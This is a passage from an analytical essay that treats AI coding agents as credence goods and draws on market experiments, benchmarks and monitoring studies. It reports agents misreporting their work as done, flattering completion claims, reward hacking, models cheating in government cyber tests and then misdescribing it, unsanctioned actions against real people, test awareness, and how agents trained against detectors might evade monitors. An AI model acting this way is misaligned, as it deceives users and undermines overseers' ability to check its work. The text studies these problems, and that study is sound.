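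### How often users notice

A false report doesn't hurt the vendor if the user believes it, so how often users catch false reports matters more here than how often agents make them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done. It found 16,118 such episodes, 22.6% of which involved an agent misreporting its own work. Objections became less frequent over time, but the share about misreporting grew.

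Developers catch some false reports. The study counts only visible objections, so it can't be used to estimate what fraction they catch. It would leave out developers who silently fixed the code, gave up on the agent, or never noticed the false report.

Yang and colleagues sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, examined at most one report from each, and found 162 reports with an unfaithful claim. At that rate, one report from each of the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues used would yield about 1,870 unfaithful reports. But Yang and colleagues started with only 1,221 recorded objections to misreporting. On these figures, at least a third of the unfaithful reports, and probably far more, drew no visible objection, since many sessions contain several reports. The estimate is crude because the search missed some objections, and some of the false claims may have been too minor for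 anyone to mention.

Whether users notice an agent's mistake seems to depend on how visible it is. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14. The increase looked wrong to anyone who remembered the previous total, and when the user asked how it could have happened, the agent recounted and found 10. In another case, an agent announced that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", which gave the service's owner no reason to look further. The health check had passed, but it had checked the old version, which was still running.

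After a user challenged a false claim, sorting it out typically took three more messages from the user, and in a tenth of cases it took more than half an hour of recorded agent activity. An AI model labelled about 40% of users' messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with software that did not work rather than with the false claim. For reputation to work, users must change vendors, but the researchers did not track whether these users did.

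Misreading what the developer wanted accounted for 27% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found. In 44% of those, or about 12% of all episodes, the developer had left out an important detail and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess. For example, one developer asked for long results to be split into pages and got a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. Escalating to the developer with a short question might have prevented many of these episodes. Developers noticed these guesses because they could see the results. They would have been much less likely to notice a guess about how to handle a rare database error.

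Buyers can make escalation easier to judge by stating rules in advance. If an owner says "ask me before deleting anything", an agent that deletes something without asking has clearly failed. Violations of explicit instructions were the most common complaint, at 38% of episodes overall and 49% in developers' command-line tools. This suggests that buyers can monitor an agent's obedience to a rule better than its judgement about when to ask. The figures do not prove that agents break stated rules more often than they misjudge unstated ones, because broken rules are easier to recognise.

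### Reports that please the reader

Even buyers who could tell an honest report from a flattering one might prefer the flattering one. Researchers call a model's tendency to echo its user's stated views sycophancy. An agent that says "all tests pass" offers a related comfort by telling the user that the work is over. The requests in Smyth and colleagues' tests expressed no view for an agent to echo, so false claims of completion do not depend on the user seeking praise.

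Reassuring language has misled AI models acting as judges. Advani found that they treated a confident closing message as evidence that an agent had finished its task. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to simulate software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its accuracy did not. They also cite the assistant SALMON, which described its own answers as helpful or perfect until its developers added a principle against judging its own performance.

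A persuasive tone alone does not always work. In another test that Yang and colleagues describe, a persuasive answer with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. The danger comes from reports that describe real work but overstate the result. One agent in their study passed 225 tests but sent its changes to the wrong place, then gave the user a mostly true report that said "Done".

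These results concern AI judges, and people may be more or less gullible. But vendors increasingly use AI judges to evaluate and train agents. If a judge rewards confident endings, training can make agents' reports more pleasing and less accurate, even if no buyer asked for that. Yang and colleagues also warn that a score that only penalised false claims would favour an agent that hedged everything, and a report that doesn't say what the agent achieved is of little use to its reader.

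### What the vendor delivered and what it charged

A buyer may also be unable to confirm which service a vendor delivered. Many AI services charge by the token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word, and the bill can include text that the model produced while working but the customer never saw. If a vendor billed for 1.2 million tokens when the model had produced 1 million, the customer would overpay by 20%, and the finished work would look the same. Economists call the same practice in car repair overcharging.

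Secretly swapping in a worse model would be a form of undertreatment. Suppose a customer pays for a model that completes 90% of tasks and the vendor substitutes a cheaper one that completes 85%. A single failure wouldn't reveal the swap, because the better model fails too. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the customer would need to check about 250 tasks, which few small firms would do.

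The companies between a buyer and a model add to the uncertainty. Smyth and colleagues reached two of their open models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosting companies. They specified the hosts and ran half of the tests with each. An ordinary customer who knows only the model's name may not know who is running it. These examples show how overcharging or substitution could escape notice, but they are not evidence that a particular vendor does either.

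Control features are especially vulnerable when a vendor substitutes a cheaper model. The cheaper model might write equally good code on routine tasks but be worse at recognising when it needs permission. It would then pass the customer's usual checks, even though it was worse in the way that customers find hardest to see.

### What logs can reveal

Logs are the strongest reason to think buyers could do better. To find out which files an agent had opened, Smyth and colleagues looked for lines of text that appeared in only one file and checked whether those lines had reached the agent. This required no judgement from a person or an AI model. A company could run the same check on every review it commissions and compare the result with what the agent claims to have read.

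The records have to be complete. Some agents pass parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, and tools store the subagents' activity in different ways. The researchers had to gather those records separately. A company that kept only the main agent's log might accuse the main agent of ignoring files that a subagent had read.

Broader claims are harder to check, even with full records. Yang and colleagues gave the model GPT-6 Astra each report and the record of the work behind it, and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They compared the results with those of their detector, which uses the same model but directs it to look for the kinds of misreporting they had found earlier. About 480 of the 2,356 claims tested were unfaithful, and the published accuracy rates imply the following approximate numbers.

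| Method | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request to GPT-6 Astra | 195 | 78 |
| Detector using the same model | 63 | 42 |

The simple request missed two in five unfaithful claims, so detection depended on what the checker was looking for as well as on access to the log. In one case, the claimed feature was "infinite scroll", but the code displayed a button marked "Load more". The detector flagged the mismatch, while the simple request found nothing clearly wrong. The detector probably also catches far more unfaithful claims than people do unaided.

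For a bank, such checks cost little compared with a bad change to its payment system. A small firm could buy them from an independent monitoring service, which would see many customers' work and could compare vendors. But the firm would have to hand over records that may contain private code and customer data. Yang and colleagues tested the detector on public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, and have not tested it inside companies.

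Monitoring may become less useful once vendors respond to it. Yang and colleagues warn that training an agent against an imperfect detector could teach the agent to evade it, so a monitor would need to keep some of its checks secret or change them often. Even so, such checks support the case for reputation in the part of the market that serves large buyers.

### Whether buyers pay for better quality

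Vendors will invest in control features only if buyers recognise better ones and will pay for them. Erlei and colleagues cite experiments in which people paid sizable premiums when a credible third party had verified a product's quality. They also cite studies in which prominent hygiene grades shifted customers towards cleaner restaurants, though dirty kitchens are easier to understand than poor escalation.

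People's willingness to pay can also be a poor guide to quality. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants could buy help with forecasting share prices from algorithms, financial experts or other participants. Participants offered the most for the algorithms' advice, although it was no better than the alternatives, and paid more than it was worth to them. A vendor could similarly charge a premium for an AI agent advertised as having "human oversight" because buyers believed the feature was good, so a high price would not prove that they were well informed.

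### A study that would settle the question

A vendor could measure the value of its own reputation with an experiment. Vendors often release new versions to some customers before others. Suppose the vendor had two versions of an agent, both good enough to sell, but one better at escalating and reporting truthfully. It could randomly assign customers to a version, without telling them which they had, and compare renewals after a year. Independent researchers would first check the logs to confirm that the versions differed in this way.

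Given the figures at the start of this section, reputation would be strong enough if the better version raised the renewal rate by at least 2.5 percentage points. If a fifth of customers normally leave each year, an experiment would need about 4,000 customers per group to detect that difference. Bad publicity would reach both groups, so the experiment would miss its effect and understate the total effect of reputation.

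Half of the customers with each version should also receive a weekly comparison of the agent's reports with its logs, along with a list of decisions the agent made without asking. That would make four groups of 4,000. The researchers could ask all the customers which failures they noticed and which of the agent's decisions they would have wanted to make themselves. They could also offer each customer the better version at a range of prices when the customer's contract ends.

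If customers renewed the better version more often even without the weekly comparison, buyers would be noticing enough for reputation to work. If they renewed it more often only when they received the comparison, buyers would be unable to see the difference in quality on their own, and certificates or monitoring could help. If renewal rates were the same for both versions, with or without the comparison, buyers would know about the failures but not mind them enough to leave. Liability or minimum standards would then be needed to protect anyone else the failures harmed. The better version might even lose customers, because it would ask more questions and report more unfinished work. Vendors would then have a commercial reason to make their agents worse at asking questions and reporting unfinished work.

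## Whether tests reveal how a system behaves in use

Buyers who can't judge an agent themselves could look for a certificate or compare insurance prices. Both are no more reliable than the tests behind them, so their usefulness depends on whether an agent that escalates and reports well in a test also does so in use.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose an agent misses a necessary question in a share p of its tasks. The chance that n independent tasks include no such failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a tester who has seen n clean tasks can reject p with 95% confidence. For rare failures, the highest rate that the tester can't reject is about

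3/n,

because e⁻³ is close to 0.05. To show that an agent misses fewer than one question in 10,000 tasks, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 tasks without a single miss.

| Tasks with no missed question | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 900 | 1 in 300 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

Even if all of the roughly 900 tests behind KPMG's certificate had tested escalation and the system had passed every one, it could still fail to escalate once in every 300 similar tasks.

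If the agent fails once, the tester needs about 47,000 tasks instead of 30,000 to support the same claim of a failure rate below one in 10,000. If the scorer misses half of all failures, the tester needs 60,000 tasks with no recorded failures. The tasks must also be independent. Running 300 situations 100 times each produces 30,000 results, but an agent that handles a situation well once will probably do so again, so the results may be little better as evidence than 300 tasks.

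Testers can save much work by concentrating on situations where the agent should ask a question. If such situations arise once in 1,000 tasks, an agent that mishandles fewer than 10% of them will miss fewer than one question in 10,000 tasks. About 30 such trials without a mistake are enough to show this. But testers have to know how often these situations arise and must not have overlooked any other kind that calls for a question. A random sample of real work has to be much larger because it relies on neither assumption.

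### Tests of escalation

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) adapted 300 software and database tasks so that each lacked three to five pieces of necessary information. One database task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent could ask a simulated colleague for help, but the colleague answered only questions about the gaps.

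The score, Ask-F1, combines precision (P), the share of questions that concerned a real gap, with recall (R), the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking:

Ask-F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

An agent that asked 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, and resolved four out of five gaps would score 14.5%. The formula therefore penalises asking needless questions as well as failing to ask necessary ones.

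The table shows results for models from early 2026. An agent solved a task if any of its three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database tasks solved with full information | Database tasks solved when it had to ask | Ask-F1, database | Ask-F1, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 57.5% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 32.1% | 35.6% |
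| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 22.3% | 33.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the four at asking about databases and the worst at asking about software. A buyer relying on a certificate based on one kind of work could therefore choose the wrong agent for another. Trinh and colleagues also found that training a smaller model on a version of the score improved its questions and its results, and that the gains carried over between the two kinds of work. Newer models may well do better.

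Every task in the benchmark has gaps, and an agent must fill all of them to solve the task. Most tasks in ordinary work can be done without asking questions, so an agent that learned to look for gaps could score well and still be tiresome to use.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested the decision to hand over more directly. Eight models made predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model then chose between acting on its prediction and escalating to a person. If escalating costs c and a wrong action costs w, the cheapest policy is to escalate whenever the chance of being right is below

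1 − c/w.

For instance, when a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, the agent should escalate if it is less than 75% likely to be right.

The models differed widely in when they escalated. The researchers told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each case, then estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. That figure was 53% for GPT-5-mini, little better than a coin toss, and 91% for GPT-5-nano, from the same family. Models also overestimated their own accuracy in two-thirds of the comparisons. The researchers could judge when escalation was right because they supplied the odds and the costs, which an agent working on a customer's database seldom has.

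*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) covers chat assistants instead of agents. It scores 25 models on six behaviours, with 500 simulated requests for each. Two of the behaviours resemble escalation. In one, a user leaves out crucial information, and the assistant should ask for it. In the other, a user argues that the assistant should make an important life decision for them and promises to act on the answer. Each response starts with ten points, and another model, o3, deducts points for faults, such as four points for clarifying questions that miss the most important unknown.

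Assistants scored an average of 24.2% for clarifying questions and 39.2% for deferring important decisions. Twelve older models scored under 10% for clarifying questions, but the newest models at the time scored between 62% and 81%. On important decisions, assistants typically expressed some hesitation but then recommended a course of action.

The judge, o3, was also one of the models tested. Three other judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, which reduces the concern that o3 favoured itself. Human raters agreed with one another less than o3 agreed with their average, so part of the difficulty is that people differ about what a helpful assistant should do. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the results as a ranking of the models.

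### Tests of truthful reporting

An agent's reporting is easier to score because testers can compare its account with its log. Small samples limit these tests too. In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues set, Claude Opus 5 left 61 reviews incomplete, and each time it either admitted this or falsely denied it. It never kept quiet, but by the 3/n rule it could still do so in about one incomplete review in 20.

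*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) examines what agents report after a tool fails. Six models produced 3,600 responses to 100 tasks that a failed tool call had blocked, and scorers checked whether each final report went beyond the agent's evidence. Agents claimed success much less often when instructions required them to report their evidence in a structured form, and most reports remained useful. A vendor could adopt such a format cheaply, but the result applies only to tasks that the agent could not complete.

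The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took banned shortcuts. When AISI asked them afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. An auditor who relied on interviewing the models would have missed much of this cheating.

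### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If an agent asks more questions when it recognises a test, its test score will be better than its behaviour in real use. For example, if it fails to ask 1% of necessary questions in tests and 5% in real use, running more trials would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not reveal the 5%.

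*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large vendors did better than its predecessors. These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, and models may not consider the question unprompted.

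Some systems, however, do recognize when they are being tested. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of runs on some tests. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80%. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was significant and "not always verbalized". Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

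A model's failure to mention being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. All six represented tests and ordinary conversations differently internally, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that it had recognised a test. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. An honest certifier would sometimes have to decline for the same reason, even though this would displease the vendor seeking the certificate.

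The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that adding or removing a model's written reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites this result alongside a 2026 study by Knecht and others, in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of several open models. It also cites work in which the effect differed in size and direction between models.

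When Anthropic weakened the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some misconduct increased modestly, mainly cooperation with misuse, but little else changed. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the company's two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in realistic conditions than it appears in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case the suspicion would also help it in real use. Thezvi thought it should not be very hard to find out which explanation is right.

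On balance, a certifier should assume that a capable agent can detect many tests, but not that detecting a test always improves its score. An agent might even behave worse in a test because it detects that a simulated action has no consequences.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. AISI built a simulation of a coding agent's work inside a company, and the models it tested could not reliably distinguish the simulated runs from real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a test built from real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. An unreleased model received each conversation up to a user's message and wrote the next reply. Models showed signs of test awareness about as rarely in these replays as in real traffic, and far less often than in conventional tests.

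### When the product changes

A certificate describes the agent that the auditor tested. Within weeks, the customer may be using a different agent because the vendor has updated the model, the customer has connected new tools, or somebody has rewritten the instructions.

Newer models are not reliably better at supporting human control. *HumanAgencyBench* also measured whether assistants decline to act as a user's partner or personal adviser. Claude 3.5 models scored between 89% and 94%, and Claude 4 models between 12% and 24%. A certificate covering this behaviour would have become badly misleading after an update that most customers welcomed.

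Small changes in wording can also change a model's behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October 2024 version scored 67% on clarifying questions, but Sturgeon and colleagues found that almost any addition to the request, including a word limit, lowered the score. Other models were less sensitive. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini how much mistakes cost and raised its reasoning setting, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65% to 87%. Customers control settings like these, so two firms using the same certified agent may get quite different judgement from it.

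An agent can fail in new ways when it gets new tools. One that only drafts invoices can't make a payment without asking until its owner connects it to the bank. Some agents can delegate work to subagents, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 may pass on a subagent's claims without checking them. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues found that agents covered more of the files when they had to delegate, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. A test without subagents would not show either effect.

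A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than they changed when its successor arrived. Changes to OpenAI's standing instructions may explain part of this variation. A certifier that retested only when a new model launched would miss it, and one that retested quarterly, as AIUC-1 requires, might not detect it for up to three months.

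### Retests, monitoring and surprise checks

Supporters of certification can reply that regular retesting would catch large changes at a reasonable cost. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an agent's failure rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, a tester would need about 2,300 trials before the change and 2,300 after it. For a rise from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the tester would need about 235,000 each time. Results from earlier quarters don't help much, because the tester can pool them only if the agent has stayed the same.

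Retests also have the same weaknesses as the original test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) presents a tool for detecting changes in how a model tends to behave, and calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". If a model behaves well in every test it recognises, its test record will look steady however it behaves in use.

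Monitoring real use avoids this problem and provides far more data. A thousand firms that each give an agent 1,000 tasks a month produce a million tasks. If agents miss one question in every 50,000 tasks, there are about 20 failures a month, and a monitor that caught half of them would soon have a useful record. Software can find false reports by comparing them with logs, but finding missed questions takes more work because someone who knows the owner's wishes has to review what the agent decided alone. Monitoring also starts only after customers have begun to bear the risk.

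In an unannounced check, an auditor buys an ordinary subscription under another name and gives the agent real work, as a mystery shopper would. The vendor can't prepare a special version for the audit, and real work contains fewer signs of a test. The auditor must repeat the check for several typical set-ups, since a bank's agent and a shopkeeper's agent may have little in common beyond the model. Unannounced checks are too expensive to run 30,000 times, so they are better for discovering that an official score is misleading than for measuring rare failures.

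Incident reports reveal failures that testers weren't looking for. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unusual data transfers that the institute's security team noticed on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of cyber skills. Some agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The evidence came from network traffic, so a certifier that looked only at test scores could have missed it. A duty to report such events would help certifiers write better tests, but buyers could not calculate a failure rate unless vendors also published how many tasks their agents had performed.

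### Comparing test results with field records

Williams and colleagues come closest to checking tests against real use. They used replayed conversations to predict how often OpenAI's models would show 20 types of misbehaviour after release, including deceiving users about tool use. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. For the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI's deliberately difficult test prompts also covered, the replays were right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%, little better than chance.

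The replays were much less reliable about exact rates. For one way of gaming the training process, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For GPT-5.4, they also did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, including tools that behaved differently. That is discouraging for predicting how agents will behave, because they depend on tools far more than chat does. The main study also left out OpenAI's coding agent and OpenAI's business customers.

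*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified real agent failures that users had reported and found that 10.3% involved an agent misreporting its own actions. That figure is a share of complaints, whereas the 37% that Yang and colleagues found is a share of work reports, so the two don't contradict each other. Neither figure can confirm a benchmark score for a particular agent.

A better comparison would use ten agents from several vendors. Before release, certifiers would publish each agent's predicted rates of false reports and missed questions in typical customer set-ups. Independent reviewers who hadn't seen the predictions would then score a random sample of logs from customers who agreed to take part. With 435 reports per agent, they could estimate a rate of 37% to within about five percentage points. To measure missed questions, they would need the owners to judge a sample of the agent's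 decisions. The reviewers would repeat the exercise after each major update to see how quickly the predictions went out of date.

Tests could be useful to buyers even if every failure rate they predicted were wrong. A shopkeeper choosing between two agents needs only the correct ranking. An insurer also needs the rate, but if real failures were consistently three times as common as the tests predicted, it could multiply the predicted rate by three. It could not set a sensible premium if the tests were accurate for one agent and wrong by a factor of 21 for the next.

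## How the remedies compare in market experiments

A remedy is worth having only if it changes what sellers do. Comparisons between real markets seldom show which remedy does this best, because markets with different rules also differ in many other ways. In a laboratory, researchers can change one rule and keep the rest of the market the same.

In 2011, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published the first large market experiment on credence goods. In it, 936 students traded in markets that covered every combination of liability, reputation, competition and verifiability. Verifiability means that the buyer can confirm which service the seller delivered, but not whether it was the one they needed.

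### The game

Each market has four sellers and four buyers. A buyer's problem is equally likely to be minor or serious, and the buyer doesn't know which. The seller learns which only after the buyer has agreed to trade. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only minor problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer and an unsolved one nothing. Sellers post a whole-number price for each treatment. A buyer who stays out of the market receives 1.6.

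Suppose an owner asks an AI agent to merge two customer lists. If the lists are tidy, a quick merge is enough. If some customers appear under two names, the agent needs to match records carefully and ask the owner about doubtful cases. If it does a quick merge anyway, or fails to ask, it undertreats the owner. If it then falsely reports careful matching, or the vendor bills for it, that is overcharging.

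The comparison is too favorable to AI products in one respect. Buyers in the game always notice undertreatment because they learn after every round whether their problem is solved, whereas the owner of the merged list may not notice it for months.

### What selfish sellers should do

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) calculate the total income of all eight players when sellers compete and care only about their own earnings. In their version, a seller without customers earns nothing.

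With no rules, a selfish seller gives everybody the cheap treatment and charges the price of the expensive one. This solves the buyer's problem half the time, so buying at price p is worth on average

0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p.

Buyers trade only if their average gain is at least 1.6, so the highest whole-number price they will accept is 3. A price of 2 would leave the seller with no profit. At 3, each sale gives the buyer an average gain of 2 and the seller a profit of 1, so four sales produce a total income of 12 for buyers and sellers combined.

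Under liability, the seller has to solve the problem. A selfish seller still charges the higher price every time, but the treatments now cost 4 on average, and competition pushes the price down to 5. Each buyer gains 5 and the seller earns 1 per sale, for a total of 24. This is the maximum possible total, since correctly treating a problem creates 10 − 4 = 6 on average.

Under verifiability, the seller has to charge for the treatment actually delivered. If the prices are 3 and 7, the seller earns 1 from either treatment and has no reason to choose the wrong one. Buyers pay 5 on average and the total is again 24. But if the prices are 6 and 8, the seller earns 4 from the cheap treatment and only 2 from the expensive one, so a careful buyer should expect undertreatment. In theory, therefore, verifiability works only if buyers can infer sellers' incentives from their prices.

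Reputation shouldn't change anything, because the players know the game ends after 16 rounds, so Klein and Leffler's reasoning about a known last sale applies.

In the 2011 experiment, by contrast, sellers could also earn 1.6 by staying out, which is more than they would earn by selling the cheap treatment to one buyer for 3. The theory therefore predicted no trade in the conditions without competition, where the software paired each buyer with one seller, unless liability or verifiability applied.

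### What 936 people did

The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade the players achieved, after subtracting what they could have earned by staying out.

| Market | No rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reputation nor competition | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Reputation only | 27% | 30% | 72% | 71% |
| Competition only | 13% | 34% | 92% | 88% |
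| Reputation and competition | 14% | 46% | 96% | 93% |

Liability had by far the largest effect. In the simplest market, it raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 82%. Sellers still overcharged in three-quarters of the cases where they could, but this cost buyers little because the two prices were usually close.

Verifiability alone did not reduce undertreatment. Sellers undertreated 60% of serious problems with it and 53% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They set prices that made both treatments equally profitable only about 4% of the time. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which would have split the gains equally between the buyer and an honest seller. But these prices made undertreatment more profitable.

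Even at the recommended prices, sellers sometimes provided the wrong treatment. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 from either treatment. A buyer with a minor problem gains 6 from the cheap treatment and 2 from the expensive one. Sellers gave such buyers the expensive treatment 38% of the time, perhaps because they disliked seeing the buyer earn more than they did. The researchers argue that concerns about fairness, which standard theory leaves out, explain much of why verifiability failed.

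Such concerns also made some sellers more honest than the theory predicts. With no rules, more than a quarter gave every buyer the right treatment in all 16 rounds. A similar share gave everyone the cheap treatment.

Reputation alone increased trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, but sellers undertreated about as often as before. Buyers became more trusting, and the researchers suggest that reputation may have made them too credulous.

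In a market without rules, competition reduced the average price paid from 7.08 to 5.35, which is less than the 6 that an expensive treatment costs the seller. Undertreatment did not fall, and buyers earned an average of 1.21 per round, less than the 1.6 they could have earned by staying out.

The paper concludes that verifiability has at best a minor effect, but this is less convincing for the bottom row of the table, which is closest to the market for AI agents. With both reputation and competition, the gains were 46% with verifiability and 14% without it, while undertreatment was 36% with it and 64% without. A regression using all the conditions also found that verifiability and reputation reduced undertreatment more together than their separate effects would suggest. Buyers who can see what a seller delivered and can switch sellers have some power, though liability still did much better.

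The experiment also suggests that sellers might oppose liability when they face competition. Without competition, liability raised sellers' average earnings from 2.69 to 3.44 per round, because more buyers were willing to trade. With competition, it reduced sellers' earnings from 2.36 to 1.23, while buyers' earnings rose from 1.21 to 4.56. AI vendors competing on price might therefore resist a liability rule that would make their customers much better off.

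### The same game with AI agents

Erlei and Meub replaced the students with copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They gave some sellers no objective and instructed others to maximise their own earnings, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the two players' combined earnings.

In 600 single-round markets, buyers always traded under liability. With no rules, they almost always bought from sellers that maximised combined earnings and never from other sellers. Sellers without an objective behaved like selfish ones, charging the high price for the cheap treatment whenever the rules allowed it.

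The buyers responded to prices but not to the incentives those prices gave sellers. Under verifiability, sellers without an objective typically charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. Every buyer traded, even though the cheap treatment was more profitable for the seller and a buyer could therefore expect to gain only 1. Selfish sellers charged 5 and 9, and no buyer traded with them, even though these prices gave them no reason to undertreat and an honest seller charging them would have left the buyer with an average gain of 3. A company that lets an AI agent choose its suppliers could make the same mistake.

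Buyers were more willing to take part when the market ran for 16 rounds, because prices fell. The table gives the average income of a whole market over the 16 rounds, without liability or verifiability. Perfect treatment would produce an income of about 384.

| Sellers' objective | Income without reputation | Income with reputation | Serious problems undertreated, without and with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
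| None | 234 | 322 | 99.8% and 87% |
| Own earnings | 244 | 156 | 100% and 100% |
| Fairness | 355 | 343 | 2% and 5% |
| Combined earnings | 347 | 343 | 6% and 3% |

Luck probably accounts for much of why reputation appeared to help a great deal when sellers had no objective and to do serious damage when they were selfish. A market should earn about 192 over 16 rounds if every buyer trades and every serious problem goes unsolved, so 322 is surprisingly high for sellers that undertreated 87% of serious problems. Fewer than the intended half of buyers' problems in those markets seem to have been serious.

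The reported rates of trade and undertreatment allow a rough correction. If exactly half of the problems had been serious, reputation would have raised income from about 172 to 203 when sellers had no objective, and from about 162 to 172 when they were selfish. With this correction, the reversal disappears and reputation has a small benefit in both cases, which is close to what the students' results would suggest.

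The effect of the sellers' instructions is much too large for this kind of luck to explain. Sellers told to care about fairness or combined earnings rarely undertreated anyone, with or without reputation. But those maximising combined earnings charged so little that the four of them together lost about 60 per market, which a real vendor could not sustain for long.

These results could mean that training an agent to care about its user would do more than any market rule. But the vendor still needs a reason to do that training, and buyers can't see whether the vendor has done it. In the experiment, one sentence of instruction almost completely changed how the sellers behaved, and the buyers couldn't read it. The experiment is also weak evidence about how agents treat the people they work for, because it used one model in an abstract role-play, with a prompt that told it to find a strategy and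 plan ahead. Erlei and Meub did not test liability over 16 rounds, so the simulations can't show whether it would have kept its lead over that many rounds.

### Taxi rides and computer repairs

Field experiments show whether real sellers exploit the same opportunities. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent three men on 174 taxi rides in Athens for *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2011). The men travelled between the same places, a minute or two apart. One spoke Greek and gave only the destination. Another spoke Greek but said he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. Hidden GPS devices recorded each route, so the researchers could distinguish unnecessary detours from false bills.

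Detours were about twice as long for passengers who said they didn't know the city. Drivers overcharged the English speaker on 19% of rides and the Greek speakers on 7%, probably because they expected a foreigner not to know the official fares. In the version published in 2013, Balafoutas and colleagues estimated the effect of not knowing the fares at about 15 percentage points. They found no effect of a passenger's apparent income, although they had found in the earlier version that passengers who looked rich were treated worse.

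The drivers cheated each passenger in the way he was least able to check. This fits the laboratory finding that verifiability can stop overcharging while undertreatment continues. A vendor that published exact records of computing time would find it harder to inflate its bills, but its agent could still do too little work.

Who pays also affects overcharging. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013), in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, arranged another 256 rides in Athens. All the passengers asked for a receipt, and half added that their employer would reimburse them. Mentioning reimbursement made overcharging about 13% more likely but had no effect on detours. A detour wastes the passenger's time whoever pays, but a passenger whose employer pays has little reason to argue about the bill.

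Computer repair shops reacted more strongly. Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) describes an experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which undercover customers took computers to 61 Austrian shops. Every computer had the same planted fault, a bad memory module. Half of the customers said they had insurance for the repair. The average bill was about €70 without insurance and more than 80% higher with it. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and from charges for time the repairers had not worked.

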